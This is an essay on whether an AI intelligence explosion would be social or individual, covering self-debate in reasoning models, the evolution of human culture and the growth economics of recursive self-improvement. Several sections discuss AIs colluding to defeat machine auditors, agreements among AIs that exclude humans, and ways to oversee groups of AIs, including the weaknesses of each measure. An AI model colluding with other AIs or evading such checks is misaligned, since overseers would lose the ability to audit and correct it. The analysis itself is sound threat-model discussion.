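Evans and colleagues argue from history that several earlier intelligence explosions each came more from a new kind of group than from a better brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, whether or not their habitats got harder. Language let knowledge build up over generations, so nobody had to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of this shared thinking into records and offices that outlasted individual workers. In one of their examples, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

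AI comes next in this series because language models learn from the written record of human social life. Evans and colleagues expect people and machines to work in mixed groups they call centaurs. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, and the same person might join several groups in a day. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could set up a smaller group. Eventually eight billion people would interact with trillions of agents, and intelligence would grow as a city does, with no single mind in charge.

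Researchers still dispute how much of the human advantage came from groups and how much from brains. Even if most of it came from groups, the earlier leaps don't show how fast the next one will be. Primate groups grew over millions of years and bureaucracies over centuries, but a group whose members can copy themselves might grow within hours.

### Arguments inside one model

Evans and colleagues also see a kind of society inside single models. Their evidence comes from experiments that two of them ran with other researchers, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The experiments examined reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. This working often includes questions, objections to the current plan and changes of course, much like a conversation between people solving a problem together.

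Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to six models. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The other four were ordinary chat models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, which were built on the same base models as the reasoning pair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read all their written working and counted how often each model asked and answered a question, shifted to another view, set two views against each other, or reconciled them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, at about 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

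After controlling for the length of the reasoning, the researchers found that the share of attempts in which a model answered its own questions was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 46 points higher for QwQ-32B than for its chat counterpart. DeepSeek-R1 also argued with itself more on harder problems. Chat models rarely did so at any size, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 kept correcting its assumptions about the molecules, while DeepSeek-V3 worked through without correcting itself and gave a wrong answer that it called a reasonable estimate.

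A habit can accompany right answers without causing them, so Kim and colleagues changed the habit directly. They took an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and used a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into 32,768 features, many of which people can roughly interpret. One feature is active on words such as "Oh!" when someone in a conversation shows surprise or realises something.

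The researchers strengthened or weakened this feature while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In separate experiments, the researchers trained two even smaller models on worked solutions, written as either a dialogue or a monologue, and then trained them further by rewarding correct answers.

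| What the researchers changed | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened the surprise feature | 27.1% | 54.8% |
| Weakened the surprise feature | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| Taught Qwen-2.5-3B from dialogues instead of monologues (after 40 steps of further training) | 28% | 38% |
| Taught Llama-3.2-3B from dialogues instead of monologues (after 150 steps) | 18% | 40% |

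They also trained Qwen-2.5-3B without any worked solutions, rewarding it only for right answers in the right format. It still began to question and contradict itself. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it eventually matched the version first trained on dialogues.

Most of the gain that doubled the model's accuracy came from one carefully chosen feature. Conversational features picked at random raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than other random features did. Weakening the surprise feature greatly reduced argument within the model's reasoning but lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Strengthening it also added about six checks of results per puzzle, so some of the benefit may come from plain checking, which a person can do alone.

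Evans and colleagues write that conversation causally accounts for the large reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. The experiments don't establish this, because they changed only small models, mostly on one number puzzle.

### Voices and minds

It is harder to tell whether text that reads like a debate comes from several perspectives inside a model. Gemini also divided each piece of reasoning among imagined speakers and gave each one a personality. When DeepSeek-R1 tried to reword a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, Gemini divided the reasoning among seven speakers, including one who suggested new versions and one who objected when a version changed the meaning.

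Kim and colleagues tested how well Gemini does this on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But each debate had at least two real speakers, so the test doesn't show how many Gemini would find in a diary where one person wavers between opposing views.

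Some evidence comes from inside the model. When the researchers strengthened the surprise feature, a wider range of features related to personality and expertise became active. However, these features respond to whatever text the model is writing, so more varied text could have the same effect. Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which something in the question biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often made up a logical explanation for it.

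The experiments give fairly good evidence that a model can reason better when it argues with itself, but very little evidence that it contains several minds. The test for collective intelligence can't settle whether it does, because the test compares a group with its best member working alone, and nobody can separate one voice, such as the objector, from DeepSeek-R1 and test it alone. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. All the imagined speakers share the same weights and learned from the same text, so they are at most different ways of using one body of knowledge.

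They may even support the opposing view, because if one model can hold a useful debate on its own, a single machine mind depends less on a society around it.

### Teams of different models

Singer and Garzino Demo, two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, agree that breakthroughs come from groups, but they don't accept one model arguing with itself as a substitute for a group. If a model's training data leave out a particular chemical reaction, the critics it simulates will generally lack that information too. They want teams of models that make different mistakes.

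One of their examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence for it that proved decisive. If everyone had reasoned the same way, the field might have dropped the right answer for good.

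Developers can make agents differ by adding randomness to their choice of words, or by telling one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Singer and Garzino Demo expect both methods to help, but they think models with different training data and designs are less likely to fail together. Such variety may be hard to get, since the leading companies train broadly similar models on much of the same text.

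In human teams, people with different methods often misunderstand each other and quarrel. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI teams to avoid most of this, and to explore with little effort what would take human researchers years. They imagine research communities with AI lead researchers, AI graduate students and even AI funding agencies. If they are right, the groups that make breakthroughs could work very fast, and it is not clear that they would need any people.

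Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithms, and AI that improves AI. All four can advance at the same time, and progress on one can speed up the rest. This weakens the contrast that Evans and colleagues draw between a growing society and a single mind that becomes more intelligent, because the society's members could also become much more intelligent as it grows.

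AI agents working as a group might form a fully automated company whose beliefs and goals differ from those of its members. They might also trade in an economy of their own.

Division of labour could also reinforce itself, because specialists save resources that the group can use to support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. But most AI specialists today are general models with different instructions, and groups of them benefit mainly from doing many things at once.

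### Machines that check machines

Evans and colleagues want people to stay involved, and they think this will take as much work on institutions for agents as on the agents themselves. Developers often shape a model's behaviour by asking people to rate its answers, then training it to give answers that people rate highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies don't depend on everyone's good character. A courtroom, for example, works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them, and agents could have similar roles.

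Governments would run AI systems to check other AI systems. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments produced by another branch of government's AI. Companies' systems would check the government's in turn. Evans and colleagues think that without such systems, the Securities and Exchange Commission will rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate trading firms whose AI systems collude.

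Machines would have to do most of the checking, because the agents would write far more than people could read. A trillion agents would be about 125 for every person alive. If each agent wrote 30 tokens a second, those 125 would write as much every second as one person could read in about 12 minutes. People could set the rules and look into a few cases, but they would understand little more of the whole than the Sumerian scribe did.

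The checks would therefore depend on machine auditors that don't share the faults of the systems they audit. If the labour department's auditor and the company's hiring software ran on the same model, the auditor might well miss the bias it was meant to find. Evans and colleagues say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role. That seems wrong for auditors, which need to differ from the systems they audit.

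### A society that leaves people out

An intelligence explosion could be social without being gradual. Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, doesn't seem to expect a slow one. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes a post in which he says that AI is advancing faster than political, economic and legal institutions were designed to handle.

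The next leap could also be social without including people. In 2013 Yudkowsky warned that humans might have no share in a distributed takeoff, because AIs could pass a better algorithm around but nobody could install it in a human brain. He compared humans to a poor country, such as North Korea, whose laws keep out foreign investment. In his comparison, an outsider could sneak in and open a shop, but would do better to invest elsewhere unless they cared about the people there.

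The history that Evans and colleagues themselves recount gives this warning some support. Language was a social leap, and chimpanzees gained nothing from it. In Yudkowsky's account, early humans moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because the genes behind their better brains never spread to chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether a coherent system is one agent or a hundred. A hundred AIs might read one another's source code and learn which promises the others would keep. Humans can't offer that kind of proof, so the AIs might reach agreements that leave humans out, with a balance of power only among themselves. He also doubts that separate AIs must have selfish interests that divide them, since the insects in a colony don't seem to.

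Cooperation of this kind could defeat the system of checks, just as an auditor would be useless if it had a private understanding with the company it audited. Human courts mostly work even though opposing lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with any one client. But lawyers live under the same laws as their clients, and judges can follow what they say. The trust that Yudkowsky describes may also be hard for AIs to achieve, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do by reading them.

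### What people could still control

In a discussion of the online essay *How Smart Are Humans?*, one participant raised the same objection, arguing that a group of AIs far cleverer than any group of humans would be as hard to oversee or confine as one great mind. The essay's author accepted this for a large group that had interacted freely for a long time. The author also expected AIs to end up with most of the power on Earth if nobody checked them, but pointed out that people can control a group in ways that don't work on a single mind.

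People could stop the copies from communicating freely and still get useful work from each one. They could make sure each AI had acceptable goals before letting it join a group, which should be easier while no single AI is overwhelmingly intelligent. They could also set the rules under which the agents first meet, which could have a lasting effect on the group, as institutions and customs do on a country. If the group's intelligence depended mainly on computing power, memory and data, they could ration those too.

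This is a good reply, but each measure has a weakness. Agents that can't communicate lose most of the advantages of a society, and a company that isolates its agents may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Rationing computing power helps much less if better algorithms let the agents do more with the same amount.

Yudkowsky also thought that local and distributed takeoff might be close enough in likelihood that governments could determine which happened, for example by giving a well-meaning project more money, computing power and researchers than its rivals. He preferred neither outcome in advance, but he thought a distributed takeoff had one advantage, that partial success would count. If one in a million cooperating AIs cared about people, about a millionth of the universe might go to things that people value, which he thought would still be quite a lot.

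Evans and colleagues worry that fear of a single great mind will lead governments to guard against a technology that may never exist. Some precautions make sense whether there is one such mind or a society of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start early because they think agreeing to share power and improving slow-moving institutions are feasible only before the explosion begins.

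## Did humans pull ahead through better brains or shared culture?

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago. Since then humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still use sticks and stones. If better brains made the difference, a machine with a better mind than a human's might repeat the jump on its own and leave people as far behind as people left chimpanzees. But the main cause may have been cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and skill over generations. In that case humans may have crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once, and a cleverer machine could not repeat the jump.

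### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. They chose children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but had not started school, because comparing apes with educated adults would mostly measure education. The tasks took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days.

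The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as its container moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze, or use a hint from the experimenter to find a reward.

| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
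| Social tasks | About 74% | 33 to 36% | 33 to 36% |

The children outperformed the chimpanzees only on the social tasks, and the chimpanzees did better at adding quantities together and at using a stick to reach a reward. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that young humans stand out for their ability to learn from other people, and that adults get most of their other mental advantages from what they learn this way.

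But the ability to learn from others is a feature of the brain, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate brains from culture. The tie on physical tasks is also hard to interpret, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children had reached the same level in a quarter of the time.

Later studies raise doubts about how much the tests can detect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. Ravens also matched the apes on a similar set of tests, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If animals with such different brains get similar scores, the tests probably miss much of what a large brain adds.

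### Why brains grew

The brains of human ancestors grew roughly threefold over the last few million years, according to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*. Yudkowsky puts the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees at about fourfold. A large brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a baby's large head makes birth difficult.

Yudkowsky infers from the brain's energy use that extra thinking remained valuable as brains grew. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking had little value, selection would favor using the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Brains grew instead, so improvements in how they worked must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. A fourfold increase in brain size was also enough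 for a very large gain in ability. By analogy, an AI might improve a great deal on existing computers.

This is a reasonable argument that bigger brains were useful, but it doesn't show what they were useful for. The two main explanations are that people needed them to outwit rivals in their own group, or to learn from each other. Good learners leave behind more that is worth learning, so brains and culture could have driven each other's growth, in which case dividing the credit between them would make little sense.

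Culture is the more plausible explanation for the later part of humans' rise. *Demography and cultural complexity* notes an apparent mismatch between brain growth and changes in tools. One possible reason is that tools also depend on how many people there are and how they live together. People had brains of about today's size long before anyone farmed or wrote, so brain size can't explain the changes of the last ten thousand years.

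### How many people it takes to keep a skill

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a group needs a certain number of people just to keep what it knows. In his model, each new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, and a larger group is more likely to include one of those few. If *N* people can learn from each other, their average skill *z* changes each generation by

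Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

Here *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, *β* is how much the copies vary, and *ε* is a constant of about 0.58. Skill holds steady when the group size *N* equals e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*). That is about 83 people if *α* is five times *β*, and about 616 for a harder-to-copy skill with *α* seven times *β*. In a smaller group, skill slowly declines even though nobody has become less intelligent.

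Henrich designed the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He argued that the Tasmanians then had too few people to learn from and lost their more complex tools. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, 2016) reply that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. To make one, they mainly broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept producing woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are much harder to make.

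*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, defends the model but leaves Tasmania to a separate paper and says that little depends on that case. The model's supporters have a clearer example of a lost skill from Tonga, where a weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition disappeared after Europeans arrived. Weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. This shows that a society can lose a difficult skill, but not that a shortage of people caused the loss.

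In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups at the time of Western contact. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that they scored complexity by counting parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13. With 250 times as many people, Hawaii had between five and six times as many kinds of tool, so a larger population helped but with sharply diminishing returns.

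Ten societies is a small sample, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read 2012) disputes both this result and the Tasmanian one. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size. In four of the others, complexity correlated only with environmental risk. The proposed reason is that people whose food supply is unreliable put more effort into their tools. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools favour risk over Henrich's model.

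Farmers and herders seem to differ. One of the two supportive studies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covers 40 small-scale groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many tools they had and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of food shortages explained no further variation.

Henrich and colleagues object that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and another contained no test. They also argue that census population is the wrong measure, because a small band that meets many others can learn from all of them. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody recorded how often prehistoric bands met. The field evidence suggests that population size matters in some societies, but it is too inconsistent to show that population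 size was the main reason humans pulled ahead.

### Fishing nets, knots and paper planes

In a laboratory, researchers can control who learns from whom. In 2013, Maxime Derex and others did this with a computer game played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. Players could see how well the others had done and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and lose the net for good. *Complexity and technological evolution* notes that this experiment was about keeping a complex technology, not making technology more complex.

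Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and others studied improvement as well as loss in an experiment published in 2014. They taught people image editing and knot-tying in chains of "generations". In some chains each newcomer learned from one member of the previous generation, and in others from five. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports markedly greater progress in the chains where newcomers learned from five people. Henrich told a reporter that it is "better to be social than smart" for producing fancy tools, according to an article on History News Network.

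More recent results are less favourable to large groups. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Planes flew further over the generations only when each person saw one predecessor's work, and people who practised alone improved about as much. Those who saw more predecessors' planes had better designs to copy, but may have had too much to remember.

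Another experiment tested whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Participants, in 14 chains of five people, adjusted the weights to make the wheel roll down a ramp as fast as possible. The wheels became significantly faster over the five generations, according to Darwinian Business' *We don't need to understand how technology works for it to evolve* (2018), but the participants did not get better at predicting which of two wheels would win.

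Individual reasoning still matters. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple learning programs build virtual objects, and found that human reasoning played an important part in new inventions. Even so, groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same amount of time. The equal time matters for AI because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person effectively has a thousand times as long to work.

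These experiments lasted hours and used small, artificial tasks. They make it plausible that a group can preserve and improve skills that no member could develop alone, but they can't measure how much this contributed over human history.

### A gain that happens once

Yudkowsky took seriously the idea that the human jump can't happen again, and set out the case as a series of arguments and replies. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. The more of the Moon landing these two differences explain, the less is left for the individual brain to explain.

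Humans needed both intelligence and communication to pull ahead. Chimpanzees probably couldn't have made much use of human culture, and would never have understood linear algebra even if someone could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. But speech and writing allowed thinking to accumulate across people and centuries. If there are no more inventions of that kind, a still better brain may not bring a second jump in ability like the one humans made.

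However, humans may have only just become able to share knowledge, and could be closer to 1% than 99% of the way to sharing it perfectly. People can talk, but they can't transfer a complete skill to someone else or produce a thousand copies of Einstein who share thoughts directly. AI copies might come close to doing both.

The counterargument is that the first 1% of sharing could have mattered more than all the rest. Yudkowsky imagines that a thousand beings with 1% sharing could outcompete a hundred million with none, while a thousand with perfect sharing could not outcompete a hundred million with 1%. If a group's power is proportional to its size, the first 1% makes each member more than 100,000 times as effective, and the other 99% multiplies that by less than 100,000. But it could still multiply it by a thousand, which would be enough for a dramatic takeoff. There could also be more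 than a thousand AI copies.

Printing also counts against the idea of a single threshold. People had been writing for thousands of years before printing, yet the gains that followed the press and the Industrial Revolution seem to have been much larger than those from speech or writing. Printing may not have caused all of these gains, since much else changed in those centuries. But if nearly all the benefit of sharing came at the start, better sharing should not have mattered so much so late.

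In a similar argument, Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* supposes that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no greater generality is possible. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing than the argument from communication. A person who can't understand linear algebra could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, given endless paper and patience, and would still not understand linear algebra. An AI that could rewrite its own code to represent each new problem well would have an ability that people lack.

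Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed important thresholds, but is extremely sceptical that none lie ahead. This seems right, because it would be a strange coincidence if the first species to build computers were already at the limit of what minds can do. This argument doesn't show that AI will cross another threshold soon, and he admits that growth records provide little evidence for or against such claims.

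### Are people the chimpanzees this time?

Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that it is misleading to compare the gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having advanced language and extensive technology. That first step can't be repeated, just as biologists can refine the theory of evolution but can't discover it again. Most of this change also happened after early humans had brains with roughly the same potential as those of modern humans.

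People can also understand a good deal about minds that would surpass them. Physics sets limits on any computer, and economics and game theory give some idea of how several powerful systems would compete. Chimpanzees have nothing similar for understanding human politics. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be completely incomprehensible. It offers less reassurance about who would hold power, since a chess player can understand exactly how a chess program works and still lose every game to it.

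Vinding also uses chess to question the idea that the smartest and least capable humans are close together on the scale of possible minds. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the human record is 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. By this measure, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating Kasparov, and their computing power grew about a millionfold in that time.

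But chess ratings have a ceiling, because they depend on results and two nearly perfect players would draw most of their games. Nobody knows of a similar ceiling in science or engineering.

The weakest part of this case, as applied to takeoff, is the claim that further improvements will be "merely quantitative". By Hanson's figures, world output has grown about a thousandfold in the industrial era, although people had language and technology long before. If AI's abilities grew that much, they would transform the world even without any new kind of ability.

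### What carries over to machines

Genewein and colleagues divide self-improvement into three routes, which they call genetic, memetic and cooperative, and match each with a way humans became more capable.

| Route | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design (genetic) | Genes, which change slowly over generations | Code, model designs and chips, which AI could help to redesign |
| Accumulated data (memetic) | Books, tools and teaching | Papers, proofs, programs and worked answers, which later models can use or learn from |
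| Division of labour (cooperative) | Specialists who don't have to grow their own food | Groups of agents, which could use the resources they save to add more specialists |

Culture contributed most to recent gains in human capability, followed by division of labour, because genes changed too slowly to contribute much. Genewein and colleagues think changes to its design could matter much more for AI, which can alter its own code quickly and in detail. Human history is therefore a poor guide to how AI might improve through redesign.

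Accumulated data could also bring quick gains. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned from its own games while its design stayed fixed. Division of labour has contributed less so far.

AI also starts with much of human culture in its training data. A new model doesn't need to rediscover writing or calculus, and training takes months, whereas human culture took many thousands of years to develop. AI's progress towards human level is therefore a misleading guide to what comes next. A model can improve very quickly while it is absorbing what people already know. Once it reaches the limits of that knowledge, it has to make new discoveries, which may take much longer.

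Training on human writing could even hold AI back. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", in which a system that has mostly learned human concepts may be poor at forming new ones from raw data. AI can add to human knowledge, and their examples include a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. But such results don't settle whether the barrier exists, because a hard proof may need only existing concepts. If the barrier does exist, running many fast copies of a system might still make up for it.

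In Henrich's model, *α* is zero for AI copies because copying a file loses nothing, so a single copy can preserve a skill that a human group might need hundreds of people to maintain. But *β* is also zero. Progress in the model comes from learners who happen to do better than their teacher, and perfect copies never do. AI copies would have to improve through different experiences or deliberate experiments.

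*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* says that a society's inventiveness depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from each other, and how varied their ideas and practices are. It argues that variety has the most potential to increase invention. Copies of a single AI model would do extremely well on contact and accurate learning but would start with very little variety.

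### How much this settles about speed

Even if better brains were the main reason humans pulled ahead, AI takeoff could still be slow. Humans had modern-sized brains long before they built cities, because a good brain is limited without much accumulated knowledge. An AI with a better design could use the knowledge humans have already accumulated, which is a reason to expect faster progress. But we can't estimate from human evolution how long it would take to find that design.

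Even if humans pulled ahead mainly through shared culture, AI takeoff wouldn't necessarily be slow. Human culture grew slowly partly because there were few people, they took years to train, and much of what they knew died with them. AI copies have none of these handicaps. They would still have to wait for experiments, and they might run short of new ideas, but neither limit depends on whether early humans pulled ahead through brains or culture.

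The evidence supports a combination of better brains and shared culture. Brains that were unusually good at learning from others made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the advances of the last ten thousand years. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe how culture moved much of human thinking from individuals to communities, with courts and scientific institutions to organise it. This makes it less likely that one slightly better mind, working without anything like a community, would suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

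Vinding goes further and argues that the history of human abilities is a reason to doubt any sudden local takeoff. That conclusion requires the community to be spread across the world, as human communities have been. But a million AI copies that already know most of what people have written could form a community inside one company.

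## How much faster does research go with more minds, or faster ones?

A company that started running a million AI researchers overnight would get less than a million times as much research, because many of them would duplicate each other's work and the easier discoveries would soon run out. Economists describe both effects with one equation, which also gives a condition for whether progress would keep speeding up or gradually stall if AI were improving AI.

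### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995, when rich countries had been hiring more and more researchers for decades without growing any faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. If *A* is the level of technology and *N* the number of researchers, then

growth rate of *A* ∝ *N*^λ × *A*^(−β)

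where ∝ means "is proportional to". In AI research, *A* stands for the efficiency of algorithms. When it doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. The parallel-work exponent λ covers duplicated work and coordination costs. When it is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once *A* has quadrupled.

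Human research effort grows slowly, however good technology gets. AI researchers are different, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If *N* rises in proportion to *A*, the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

and growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Every doubling of *A* then makes growth about 15% faster, and if *A* was tripling each year at the start, the equation gives an infinite *A* after about four and a half years. With a β of 0.7, every doubling makes growth about 13% slower, and the process fizzles out.

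No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must eventually fail. But the result doesn't depend on an unusual theory of intelligence. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard models of growth through research generally predict an explosion once an economy can reinvest its output to make more labour. The assumption that *N* rises in proportion to *A* is weaker, because an algorithm that reduces the compute needed to train a model doesn't always reduce the compute needed to run it.

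### More minds or faster ones

If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers raise the rate of progress by a factor of about 32, the square root of a thousand. A hundred times as many researchers, each working ten times as fast, do the same amount of work but raise the rate 100-fold if nothing else holds them up. The extra people contribute a factor of ten. The extra speed contributes another factor of ten because, unlike extra people, it shortens the steps that must be done in sequence. A community whose members all think and reply ten times as fast gets through a decade of research in a year.

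The value 0.5 is only an example, since nobody has measured λ well. If 0.5 is right, the copies' slowness is a serious handicap. Colossus 2 could run 25 million agents, each at about a third of human speed. Compared with the 10,000 people at the leading AI companies, their numbers would raise the rate of research 50-fold, but their slowness would cut that to about 18-fold, even if all of them could do research.

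A sudden increase in the workforce can make a takeoff fast for a while, even when λ is below β and the acceleration can't last. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, and a company suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers, whose number then grows in proportion to *A*. Progress starts at 32 times the old pace and gradually slows, returning to the old pace once *A* has risen a thousandfold. If *A* was tripling each year before the increase, that thousandfold rise takes about 21 months instead of more than six years.

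### Work that keeps its old speed

These figures assume that every part of research speeds up together. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the result when one part doesn't. If a share *p* of the work keeps its old speed and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

In a ten-week project with two weeks of waiting for an experiment, infinitely fast researchers would still need the two weeks. When a fifth of the work keeps its old speed, the limit is therefore five times, which wipes out most of the difference between more minds and faster ones:

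| A thousand times as much work (λ = 0.5) | Nothing holds it up | 2% keeps its old speed | A fifth keeps its old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many researchers | 32 times the rate | 20 | 4.4 |
| 100 times as many, each 10 times as fast | 100 | 34 | 4.8 |
| 10 times as many, each 100 times as fast | 316 | 43 | 4.9 |
| The same number, each 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 | 48 | 5.0 |

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make 50 times the progress. By Amdahl's law, that implies that only about 2% of the work can't go any faster, which seems low for a field that depends so much on experiments. It also conflicts with his guess that processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. A fivefold gain would mean that researchers spend 80% of their time waiting for computers, which leaves only 20% for thinking, not the 98%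 that his first guess implies. Both guesses were rough, and the law doesn't account for experiments that people would try only if they had faster processors.

The share of research that keeps its old speed can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets each chip do more AI work and also moves some tasks from people to AI. Cutting the human-only share from 20% to 2% would raise Amdahl's limit on the speedup from 5 times to 50 times. Extra copies of the AI could not raise that limit. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it covers only the human bottleneck.

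Companies are already handing over the tasks that AI can do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, the agents' total effort was still below the humans'. Tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time and could then slow the rest of the research.

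### Ideas that get harder to find

Plenty of evidence suggests that β is above zero. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported in 2020 that research productivity had fallen sharply in many fields, from farming to semiconductors. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This finding doesn't show that AI research must fizzle, because the condition compares β with λ and not with zero. While growth is steady, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty, so

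λ/β = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *N*

and a ratio above 1 means acceleration. In those four decades the number of chip researchers doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. The ratio is about five. If the number of researchers had somehow risen in step with the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated, even though each researcher was achieving less. For the US economy as a whole, the same economists' figures give a ratio of only about a third.

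AI software seems to be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the leading companies' staff and chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1. But the estimates they cite for yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If research effort tripled each year, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

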